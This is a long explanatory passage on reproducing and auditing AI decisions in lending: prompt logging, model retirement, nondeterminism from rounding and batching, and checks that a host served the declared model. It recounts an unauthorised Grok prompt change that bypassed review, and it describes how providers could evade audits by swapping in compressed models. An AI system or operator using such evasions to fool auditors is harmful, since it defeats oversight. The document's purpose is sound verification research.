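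xAI began to publish its prompts after an incident in which a change of prompt had drastic effects. On 14 May 2025 its chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X, started to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that at about 3.15 that morning, Pacific time, somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever did it got round the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised extra checks and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) pointed out.

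Suppose Grok had been deciding loans that morning, and the log held the application, the model version and the verdict. An auditor who re-ran a case the following week with the approved prompt might get a different verdict. Since the application and version were the same, she would know something else had changed, but not what. To find out, she would need the prompt the software actually sent.

A published record of prompts can be incomplete. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed a prompt with a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the line was missing from xAI's published prompt history. The company updated that history by hand, and Willison urged it to publish each new prompt automatically. A bank's software should likewise save each complete prompt automatically when it is sent, because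 a folder of approved prompts shows only what the staff meant to send.

### Decisions made with a rented model

A bank that has saved the prompt still needs the model. In Han's first study, the comparison of four Claude Opus releases, the instructions and the 32 cases stayed the same. There were eight cases each on credit, trading, money laundering and portfolio rebalancing, and each release decided every case three times. Han scored historical reproducibility as follows:

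R_H(t) = (1 / |C|) Σ_c 1[ŷ_c(t) = ŷ_c(t₀)]

C is the set of cases, and ŷ_c(t) is the most common verdict on case c from the system in use at time t. The square bracket equals 1 if that verdict matches the one from the original date t₀, and 0 otherwise. The cases had no real history, so the first release's verdicts served as the originals. After the second release, the number of matches fell from 32 to 29, and the score fell from 1.000 to .906.

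Every changed verdict became more cautious, for example going from "buy" to "hold". The third and fourth releases departed from the original on different cases, so a bank could not work out from the score which past decisions to re-examine. Han does not argue that the later verdicts were worse, and some may have been better. The 32 cases are too few to show how common such changes are. Even if they were a random sample, three changes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 25 per cent. The study shows that a bank can lose the ability to recover a decision without changing anything itself.

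Each release had its own dated name, so a bank could delay this by calling the old release for as long as Anthropic offered it. The study gives no evidence that a provider silently replaced a model under an unchanged name.

Providers can also withdraw the settings that a re-run requires. When Han sent Claude Opus 5 a request with the temperature at zero, the service returned an error because the setting was "deprecated". It had never let users choose a seed. The small model that Han ran locally repeated every verdict at zero temperature. Without zero temperature or a fixed seed, the average share of its runs that agreed with a case's most common verdict fell to 83 per cent for a single call and 74 per cent for a chain of ten agents.

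Claude Opus 5 was much steadier without the settings, with only the one stray verdict in 960 runs, so the missing temperature control may make no difference for most applicants. But Lind's auditor could not rule out that her denial was a stray verdict too. Keeping the setting would not have removed all doubt either. A hosted Claude Haiku model, fixed to a dated release and a temperature of zero, gave one deviating verdict in 320 runs, possibly because of numerical noise in the hardware.

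Other controls are also disappearing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2, launched on 9 November 2026, has a "thinking" step that is always on. Han had switched off this kind of step in all his commercial tests, so nobody could repeat his procedure exactly on the new model.

Many lenders could run into these problems on the same day. Han examined 24.4 million American mortgage applications from 2019 to 2023 in the six states with the most filings. Two underwriting systems, owned by government-sponsored mortgage companies, handled between 78 and 90 per cent of the automated decisions in each year. More than a third of the lenders sent over 99 per cent of theirs through a single provider. If the owner of such a system changed it without keeping the old version, nobody could re-run the earlier decisions for a large part of the market. The filings do not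 show whether this has happened, because they do not record model versions or whether anyone kept them.

### Recovering the denial in case 2270

Most of these difficulties don't apply to the credit model in Han's third study, because a bank could own it outright and it makes no random draws. Refreshing it still changed 23 of the 1,937 decisions, so R_H = 1,914/1,937 = .9881.

Case 2270's score was .0080 above the .55 cutoff for denial, and the refresh lowered the score by .0092, so it crossed the cutoff and the decision changed. The 23 borderline scores moved no further than those of typical applicants. Decisions also changed with cutoffs other than .45 and .55. Han tried 39 pairs, and every pair produced at least 14 changed decisions.

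An auditor who has only the new version of the bank's model cannot tell whether a mismatch with the record arose because the bank refreshed the model or because an employee changed a referral to a denial. If she runs the old version, she gets .5580 and the denial again, which clears the employee, and she can then test the stated reasons.

Keeping the old version would cost the bank almost nothing, because it consists of eighteen numbers and a few lines of code. The auditor needs the five weights, the constant b and the two cutoffs, plus five averages and five spreads, because a model of this type rescales each fact using its average and spread in the training data before multiplying it by its weight. All of these numbers have to come from the same version. Combining old weights with new averages would give a slightly wrong score, which could change the decision in a case like 2270, where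 the margin was only .0080.

A large language model takes far more storage, but a bank that runs one on its own machines can keep it in the same way. Han recommends an "executable evidence bundle" containing the weights, the tool replies, the temperature and seed, the messages between agents and the cutoffs. If the provider of a rented model will not release it, he suggests that the bank run a model locally or give the rented one less authority, for instance by requiring a person to approve important decisions. The second option resembles Buijsman's arrangement, in which an employee is accountable for every denial.

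Han also wants banks to reauthorise a system whenever its model, settings or arrangement of agents changes, not only at fixed intervals. He expects all this to reduce speed and flexibility, but did not measure by how much. American bank regulators revised their model risk guidance in April 2026 and, as he notes, left generative and agentic AI outside its scope.

### The logs that European law will require

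The European Union's AI Act requires logs from systems that it classes as high-risk, including AI for credit assessment, employment and law enforcement. For these uses, the duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Legislators attributed the delay partly to the late preparation of technical standards.

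If a bank puts a high-risk system into service before the start date, the rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Whether they apply may therefore depend on whether a new release of a rented model counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

The European Commission's *Article 12* page says that a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system on the market and in use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary, Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs of these events for at least six months if they are under its control. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets the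 same minimum for deployers such as Lind's bank, again only for logs under their control. Other laws, particularly data protection law, may set a different period, and financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires. Article 26 also entitles Lind to know that the bank used a high-risk system on her, but it does not entitle her to the logs.

Article 12 does not require these logs to be sufficient for a re-run. Its stated purposes concern the system's safety and operation, not reconstructing the decision in a single case. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. Those systems must be able to log the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the inputs that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list includes neither the model version nor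 the match threshold, so an auditor could not re-run a face match from these items alone.

The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record for a credit system. Technical standards should eventually fill the gap. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that an international standard on logging and its European counterpart had both advanced but neither was final. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, the European draft covers how to identify the events worth logging and what to provide for monitoring. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard published in support of the Act, which deals with quality management rather than logging.

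A bank left to choose what it logs might follow present practice. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) describes typical logs as covering inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. Such a log would include the bank's instructions and the retrieved passages only if "inputs" means the complete prompt as sent, rather than just the application form. The list omits decoding settings and cutoffs. The paper's own objection to these logs is that many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to decide or check. In Lind's case, a re-run could reproduce the word "deny" without showing whether a loan officer had looked at the file before the letter went out.

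The three articles also don't require providers to keep the model itself available. They require companies to keep logs, but a log may contain only the model's name. The four Claude releases in Han's first study spanned 185 days, or about six months. A welfare office that used such a model and kept its logs for the six-month minimum could therefore have a complete record of a decision by a model that is three releases old and no longer available.

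## Why the same input can give different outputs

Suppose the bank kept a complete record of Marta Lind's denial and can still run the model that made it. Her auditor sends the model the 3 March prompt, word for word, with the temperature at zero, which should remove randomness. The new text may still differ from the old, and occasionally the verdict will too. This nondeterminism comes from how computers round numbers, combined with how servers divide their work.

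### A sum that depends on its order

A computer stores most numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. The exact total is 1,012. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. The other two 4s are lost the same way, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first pair gives 1,000 and the second gives 8, and it rounds their sum of 1,008 to 1,010. Neither total is a malfunction, and they differ by 10 only because the numbers were added in a different order.

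A language model adds up thousands of products to get each logit, often in bfloat16, a format precise to between two and three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Changing the order changes the last stored bit of the total in bfloat16, though this particular sum stays the same in a 32-bit format, which keeps about seven digits.

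### Other customers' requests

When a language model generates text, the same input can give different outputs because the order in which numbers are added changes with the batch, the group of requests processed together. Horace He showed this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. A popular explanation attributes the differences to the graphics chips (GPUs) that run the models. A GPU divides a sum among many small processors, and if it added their results as they arrived, the order would depend on which processor finished first. But in He's test, a GPU that repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times returned the same bits every time.

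Handling one request at a time would leave most of the chip idle, so a server groups requests into a batch and computes the next token for all of them together. Requests join and leave between tokens, so the batch size depends on how many people are using the service. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how batch size can change a result, using two processors and a request that needs the sum of four numbers. If the request is alone, the software gives each processor two of the numbers, so that neither is idle, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, it gives each processor whole sums, and each sum is added from left to right. With the numbers above, Lind's request would produce 1,010 when the service is quiet and 1,000 when it is busy.

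Other customers' requests affect the auditor's result only through the shape of the batch, not through their wording. The server is deterministic in that exactly the same set of requests gives the same outputs. But she does not know who else was using the service on 3 March, so she cannot send that set again.

### From a rounding error to a different text

A small error in the logits changes the output only if two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which a model was about to write either "know" or "have". In one run "know" led by 49.75 to 43.91 per cent, and in another "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measure how close such contests are by the margin

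g = ℓ₁ − ℓ₂

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the highest and second-highest logits. The token flips if rounding shifts this difference by more than g in the wrong direction. In three small models, the typical margin was between 4 and 19, but at about 1 per cent of tokens it was below 0.1. Moving a model to another type of chip shifted the difference by a median of 0.063.

In Lind's case "deny" beat "refer" by 0.5, about eight times that shift. If the verdict is the first word the model writes, it will probably survive a re-run at zero temperature. Many models write out their reasoning first, though, and any token of the reasoning can flip. If p is the chance of a flip at one token, the chance that a text of L tokens diverges somewhere is

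1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

The figures from Cooper and colleagues put p at roughly 0.3 per cent for a change of chip. A ten-token answer would then diverge about 3 per cent of the time and a 500-token explanation about 78 per cent of the time. (Their own predictions of this kind were typically one and a half times the measured rate, so these numbers may be somewhat high.)

When one token changes, the model continues from a different text, and the difference grows. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a model with 8 billion weights, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most differed again almost immediately.

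In the best-known demonstration, described in He's post, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, at zero temperature. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so only the wording differed at this point. When the lab replaced the parts of the software whose order of addition depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is strong evidence that batching was the cause.

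At higher temperatures, the same input can give different outputs even with a fixed seed, because the seed fixes the random draw but not the probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that the noise hardly affects probabilities near 0 or 1 but matters between 0.2 and 0.8. Lind's "deny", at 57 per cent, and "refer", at 35 per cent, are both in that range. If rounding lowered the logit of "deny" by 0.06, its probability would drop from 57.4 to 55.9 per cent, and her denial would become a referral for about 15 seeds in every 1,000.

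### Experts and chips

Many large models, including the Qwen model in that demonstration, have a mixture-of-experts design. At each layer, a small router scores a set of subnetworks, called "experts", and sends the token to the few that score highest. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can swap them. The token then goes through different weights, which changes the computation more than the rounding error alone would. Zhao and colleagues suggest this as a plausible explanation for one of their results. They used a method that generates text in ordinary batches and discards whatever fails a consistency check. It discarded 24 per cent of the tokens from a conventional model with 32 billion weights, but 45 per cent from a mixture-of-experts model of similar size. They did not track the router, so the explanation remains a guess.

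The type of chip can also change a model's output. Different generations of NVIDIA's chips round differently inside their matrix units, in ways the company does not document, and its software uses a different order of addition for each. Cooper and colleagues gave three small models sets of mathematics and science problems on three types of chip, always at zero temperature. Depending on the model and the test, the output text differed between at least two of the chips for 31 to 100 per cent of the problems.

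They also had a false alarm when a series of tests ran past midnight. One model's template inserted the current date into the system prompt, and the change of date alone altered up to 38 per cent of the texts.

### How often the verdict changes

For an applicant, a reworded paragraph matters much less than a changed verdict. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured both. They gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, with the temperature at zero and the seed fixed. These were the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o on six of the sets, when the prompt included a few worked examples:

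| Questions | Same answer in all ten runs (per cent) | Same wording in all ten runs (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 99.6 | 46.0 |
| Putting three objects in order | 99.6 | 36.8 |
| Spotting a joke in an altered title | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| European history | 81.2 | 9.1 |
| Professional accounting | 66.7 | 4.6 |
| College mathematics | 50.0 | 0.0 |

The wording nearly always varied more than the answer. But on a third of the accounting questions, GPT-4o gave at least two different answers across ten runs. Across the study, answers tended to be less stable when outputs were longer. Atil and colleagues also ran one of the models on their own machine, without the usual methods for speeding up a server, and there it gave the same output every time.

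Accuracy varied by up to 15 per cent between runs. The study is better known for a gap of about 70 per cent between two composite scores, one made by taking the best of the ten runs' answers to each question and the other by taking the worst. For Mixtral, an open model, these scores were 75 and 3 per cent on college mathematics. No two runs differed by that much, so the gap exaggerates how much a test score can move. But it also gives the share of questions that the model got right in some runs and wrong in others, which matters more to someone like Lind.

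Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For a small model that reasons at length before answering, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9 percentage points on a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, which amounts to fewer than three problems. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point, even though more than 90 per cent of its output texts diverged. As with Han's refreshed credit model, the overall score can stay steady while individual decisions change.

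These models are all old or small, and they were tested on exam questions rather than decisions such as loan applications. Han's test of a hosted Claude Haiku model, in which a single verdict differed, was closer to real use, but it used only a few invented cases. Verdicts probably change rarely when the case is clear and more often when the model assigns similar probabilities to different verdicts.

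*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that an organisation need not make every run of a model technically deterministic, as long as the variation does not affect the official outcome. A bank could take this view and store only the word "deny". Storing only the outcome would be harder to defend if the model also wrote the reasons in Lind's letter, because a re-run could confirm the denial but give her different reasons for it.

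### Remedies and what they cost

The direct remedy is a batch-invariant kernel, which Thinking Machines Lab used. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, and a batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. It is slower because no single order suits both large and small batches. On a model with 8 billion weights, a set of 1,000 requests that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with an improved one, which is still about 60 per cent longer than normal.

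Two widely used open-source programs for serving models, SGLang and vLLM, have since added batch-invariant modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the first. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the second, which is optional and may reduce performance. Gond and colleagues object that in SGLang one request can slow down all the others in its batch. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable result, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second.

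Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens in ordinary batches and checks them afterwards. The server runs a stretch of tokens, say 64, through the model again in a pass of fixed size, which always adds numbers in the same order. If the two versions differ, the server keeps the text up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the checked one, discards the rest and continues from there. Only requests that ask for repeatability go through this check, so in the test with 11 requests the server still produced 911 tokens a second.

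CoRun, Zhao and colleagues' system, keeps the batch the same size instead. It processes each prompt by itself, then generates text in batches of, for example, 256 places, filling the empty ones with dummy tokens. It produced 15 to 324 per cent more output per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but with only one active request it was slower than that mode once the batch had more than 64 places. Zhao and colleagues prove that the method gives identical texts if the kernels behave as the researchers describe. Their direct test, however, used 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens of output, which is long enough for a verdict but not for the reasoning before it.

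The two groups disagree about how fast LLM-42 is when every request needs a repeatable result. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's batch-invariant mode in all but one of their tests. Zhao and colleagues, who were comparing it with their own system, found it slower than batch-invariant kernels. Gond and colleagues measured speed on only one model, with 8 billion weights, so their result may not carry over to larger ones. Both sets of results favour LLM-42 for a server that handles a few loan decisions and a lot of ordinary chat.

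EigenAI, a commercial platform, keeps as much of the environment constant as it can. In *EigenAI* (2026), Alves, Stephens and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts on two machines with NVIDIA's H100 chip and computed a digital fingerprint of each prompt together with its logits and output. Every fingerprint matched in 10,000 runs. During development, faulty memory had caused mismatches until the team turned on error correction. No fingerprints matched between an H100 and the older A100. The logits differed by only about one part in ten million. Because the fingerprint covers the logits as well as the text, the texts may have been the same.

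Cooper and colleagues built ReproFuse to produce the same text on different chips. It uses 32-bit arithmetic, but they show that higher precision alone cannot be enough, because ten times the precision only makes flips ten times rarer. ReproFuse therefore also fixes the order of addition and avoids the matrix units that round in undocumented ways. In 11 of 12 tests, all texts matched across three types of chip. In the twelfth, the text differed for one problem, but the final answer was the same. An auditor without the right chip may be able to use the system in *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), which reproduces an NVIDIA chip's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, though much more slowly.

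Every remedy assumes the same weights, prompt and settings. The other conditions differ:

| Remedy | Measured cost | What else must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | 24 to 36 per cent less output in SGLang on a small model; up to 74 per cent less in vLLM on large ones | Chip type, software, usually the number of chips |
| LLM-42 | About 2 per cent less output when one request in 11 needs it; up to 11 per cent of tokens recomputed when all do | Chip type, software, size of the checking pass |
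| CoRun | Generation peaks at 83 per cent of normal speed; very inefficient with few requests | Chip type, number of chips, software, number format, batch size |
| EigenAI | 2 to 5 per cent on single operations; no comparison on a busy server | Chip type, driver, software |
| ReproFuse | 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast as an earlier 32-bit method, which is itself slower than normal serving | Software; tested on three NVIDIA chips and small models |

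### Principle, price and supplier

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition of large models a "tractable engineering problem", and the evidence supports this for text models. Nothing in the mathematics of a language model makes its output random at zero temperature. *Dating the Model* (2026) suggests "practical non-determinism" as a more accurate name, because a model returns the same output whenever the whole configuration is the same. Image generators are further behind, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports no known evaluation of an equivalent remedy for them.

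If the server made Lind's decision in an ordinary batch and nobody recorded the batch's shape, no amount of money can later recover the order of the additions. An auditor who then turns on a deterministic mode gets a repeatable answer, but it may differ from the original. The bank therefore has to use such a mode when it makes the decision. Otherwise, the auditor can only use statistical tests that tolerate some noise.

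Making outputs repeatable slows computation, which matters more to some operators than to others. A provider that serves millions of chats would need far more chips if its output fell by a third. A loan decision takes perhaps a few thousand tokens, so even if the computing cost doubled, a bank would spend very little on it compared with a loan officer's time. The slowdown also appears to be shrinking. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer's report on its own model, describes batch-invariant kernels with "minimal performance overhead", built to help with debugging and training, not for auditors. *Detent* (2026), which stops the state of the batch from affecting which kernel the software selects, claims near-normal speed.

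For most banks, the choice of supplier now matters more than the technology. A bank that runs an open model on its own machines can already turn on a batch-invariant mode, but one that rents a closed model has to accept the provider's batches, kernels and chips, and may not be able to set the temperature. That bank can ask for a deterministic mode in the contract or move its loan decisions to a supplier that offers one. It should also ask how long the supplier will keep the chips. Keeping them for six months is easy, but a mortgage dispute can arise ten years after the decision, and by then the auditor may need a machine that no data centre still runs.

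## Checking that the declared model made the decision

The record of Marta Lind's denial names only the model that the bank's software requested. The supplier may have run a compressed copy to save money, or run the right model on faulty software. Since rounding alone can change the text of a re-run, her auditor needs a way to tell changes caused by rounding from those caused by a different model or faulty software.

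### Right name, wrong output

A company can make mistakes even when serving its own model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. From 5 August, the company's software sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer prompts. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first, but after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16 per cent in the worst hour. A customer whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to get the same server again. A second fault put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions. The third fault, caused by a bug in a compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for a chip), sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

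If that had happened to Lind's verdict, "deny" would have dropped out, and the software would have drawn "refer" 82 per cent of the time and "approve" 18 per cent. The log would still have shown the right model. Anthropic's own tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The compiler bug was also erratic, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Users' complaints led the company to investigate.

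The risk grows when other companies host the model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and many firms rent out access to them. For Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the developer sends 4,000 requests to each host and checks whether the model calls a tool, such as a search engine, on the same requests as it does on Moonshot's own service. The score is

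F₁ = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of requests on which both called a tool, FP the number on which only the host did, and FN the number on which only Moonshot did. Moonshot's service averages just 84 per cent against itself on the K2-0905 release, because the software draws tokens at random, so the developer set the pass mark at 80. In November 2025 most hosts passed, but Groq scored 70 per cent and Nebius 51. Anyone can run a similar comparison with EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, which replays Moonshot's prompts against a host.

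A host can score low without cheating. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran the genuine K2 weights on vLLM, the open-source serving program, and got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. vLLM had left out the marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of answering it. Fixing this and some smaller problems raised the number to about 1,000. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many other complaints to wrong decoding settings, but also reports widespread differences between Moonshot's own service and other hosts.

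Whether the cause is greed or a missing marker makes no difference to an applicant. But these scores are based on thousands of requests together, and Lind's auditor has only one text to examine.

### Scoring a text token by token

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents Token-DiFR (Token-Divergence-From-Reference), a method for checking existing text that is designed to tolerate rounding noise. The auditor needs the declared weights, the prompt, the settings, the seed and the recorded text.

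It relies on the way most modern serving programs pick a token. The program adds random noise to every logit and takes the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. With this noise, each token is selected with exactly its intended probability. The seed determines all the noise, so an auditor who has the seed can regenerate the noise.

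She feeds the prompt and the bank's whole text through her own copy of the model in a single pass, which gives her the logits at every position. At each position she adds the noise and sees which token her copy would have chosen, given the bank's text up to that point. In an ordinary re-run, where the model generates a new text, one rounding error can change everything after it. Here it causes only one mismatch, and the comparison resumes at the next token.

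The score for a token is the gap between two noisy logits:

δ = z_v − z_c

where v is the token that wins in the auditor's calculation and c is the one in the record. If they are the same, the score is zero. The auditor caps very large scores so that one freak value cannot dominate, and a token that the settings should have excluded gets the maximum.

Suppose the seed for Lind's verdict gives the following noise at a temperature of 1:

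| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | Score if the record has this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deny | 2.00 | 0.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
| refer | 1.50 | 0.77 | 2.27 | 0.03 |
| approve | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 2.50 |

The auditor's copy chooses "deny", so the score is 0 if the record also has "deny" and 2.30 − 2.27 = 0.03 if it has "refer". Cooper and colleagues found that a change of chip typically shifts the difference between two logits by about 0.06, so rounding could explain a score of 0.03. It could hardly explain 2.50, the score if the record has "approve". The check would therefore expose an employee who had changed the denial to an approval but not one who had changed it to a referral, though such near ties are rare.

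A single token's score is usually weak evidence, so the auditor averages the scores of many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest runs. To calibrate the test, she runs the declared model herself on every kind of chip and software she is willing to accept, scores those texts the same way and checks how high their averages go. She then sets a threshold that few honest batches exceed, perhaps one in a hundred, and marks any batch above it as suspect.

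### What the scores detect

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using 2,000 prompts and several combinations of chips and software. They also ran each model with deliberate faults. The most serious were a wrong seed and 4-bit compression, which stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 and makes the model cheaper to run. Subtler faults included 8-bit compression of the cache where the server keeps intermediate results, and a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.

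In honest runs, more than 98 per cent of tokens usually matched, although the figure fell to 97 per cent for the largest model on an older chip and 95 per cent with a different serving program. With 4-bit compression, 92 or 93 per cent still matched. Counting matches is therefore a rather poor way to tell honest models from compressed ones, and much of the method's power comes from the size of the gaps.

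The usual measure of such a test is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect test 1. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens of output. That figure takes every possible threshold into account, including ones that would accuse many honest banks. The next table gives a stricter version for the largest and most difficult model, which counts only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1 per cent of honest batches:

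| Tokens in batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If the bank's model writes only the word "deny", the auditor learns almost nothing about compression from it. A few hundred tokens of reasoning would be enough to expose a heavily compressed model. To detect a compressed cache, she would have to pool the texts of many applicants, and the result would apply to the batch, not to Lind's decision.

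The checker missed the small change in temperature because runs of this model with the declared settings already differ a good deal between chips, and those differences hid the change. When the checker used the same chip and software as the provider, it could detect even this change from a few thousand tokens. Most regulators could not match every bank's machines, but they could ask for a sample of decisions to be run on one agreed configuration.

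The different serving program is a harder case, because it ran the largest model's correct weights at the correct settings, yet its gaps were about as large as those from a compressed cache. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main baseline and said that users must decide whether such differences matter. For a regulator this is a policy decision, which it should make and write into the rules before anyone runs the test. Otherwise a bank that fails could argue that its configuration should have counted as honest.

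In November 2025, the same group tried the method on five companies that hosted Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They requested text at temperature zero, where sampling adds no noise and needs no seed. Groq's scores were close to those of the uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with its advertised 8-bit compression. The other three companies' scores diverged more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. As with Kimi K2, a high score showed that something differed from the specification, but finding the cause required further investigation.

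A provider that knows about the audit could run the full model for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for everything else. An auditor can get around this by checking real decisions afterwards, with the settings they were made with, but only if the provider lets customers set the seed and discloses how its software uses it. Han found that Claude's service has never accepted a seed. Some providers also speed up their servers by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Karvonen and colleagues have sketched a version of the test for this setup but have not tried it, and the provider would have to record how it chose each token. An outsider can apply Token-DiFR to a closed model only if the owner gives her some way to use the weights.

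### Tests that need only samples

Other tests work without the seed or the record. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin give the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service, then test whether the two sets of texts could have come from one distribution. They compare the texts in pairs and count the positions where the two texts differ. If pairs from different sets differ more than pairs from the same set, and chance wouldn't explain the gap, the service is running something other than the declared model.

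*AgentProv* (2026) applies a test of the same family to the tools that a model chooses to call. When there are only a few possible answers, the calculation comes down to the squared differences between two sets of frequencies:

T = Σᵢ (φᵢ − ψᵢ)²

Here φᵢ is the share of the trusted copy's runs that give answer i, and ψᵢ is the same share for the service. T does not stand for temperature. Suppose the trusted copy would deny Lind's application 57 per cent of the time, refer it 35 per cent and approve it 8 per cent, while the service gives 50, 40 and 10. Then T = 0.07² + 0.05² + 0.02² = 0.0078. With 100 runs on each side, chance alone produces a T of about 0.011 on average, so this difference would go unnoticed. With 2,000 runs on each side, chance produces about 0.0005, so the difference is easy to detect.

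The rank-based uniformity test, by Zhu and colleagues, takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the declared model. It then uses the local copy to rank the service's answer among the local ones. If the service runs the declared model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so answers that cluster in one part of it indicate a difference. Zhu and colleagues could not reliably tell an 8-bit version of a model from the original this way, whereas Token-DiFR could with a few thousand tokens.

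Tests of this kind are also easier to fool, because many different texts have the same statistics. Karvonen and colleagues showed this with a simpler, related test, which measures how improbable the recorded tokens are on average, according to the checker's copy of the model. They compressed a model and lowered its temperature until its average matched the honest model's. The simple test did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the compression, because a cheat who has to match a known seed has very little freedom.

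Sampling tests the service as it is now, so it cannot show which model decided Lind's case on 3 March. But an auditor can do it without the provider's cooperation or knowledge. *Model Equality Testing* does not require the weights if the auditor has trusted samples from another source. Someone who had saved a few thousand answers from a closed model in March could test in June whether the provider was still serving the same model.

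### Fingerprints of the computation

Two slightly different computations usually produce the same word, so matching words are only weak evidence that the declared model ran. The numbers inside the model, called activations, differ even when the words match. In TOPLOC, a method by Ong and colleagues, the provider saves the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer, and the auditor recomputes them and compares.

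Activation-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues developed alongside Token-DiFR, compresses the activations differently. Both sides use a shared random matrix P to squeeze a list of several thousand activations, a, into a short one, and then measure the distance between the provider's list and the auditor's, â:

d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

Random projections of this type roughly preserve distances, so they lose little of the signal. The method detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and the provider stored 25 to 75 per cent less data than with TOPLOC for the same accuracy. This is a large improvement for a system that writes one-word verdicts, but the bank must have the fingerprints made at the time of the decision.

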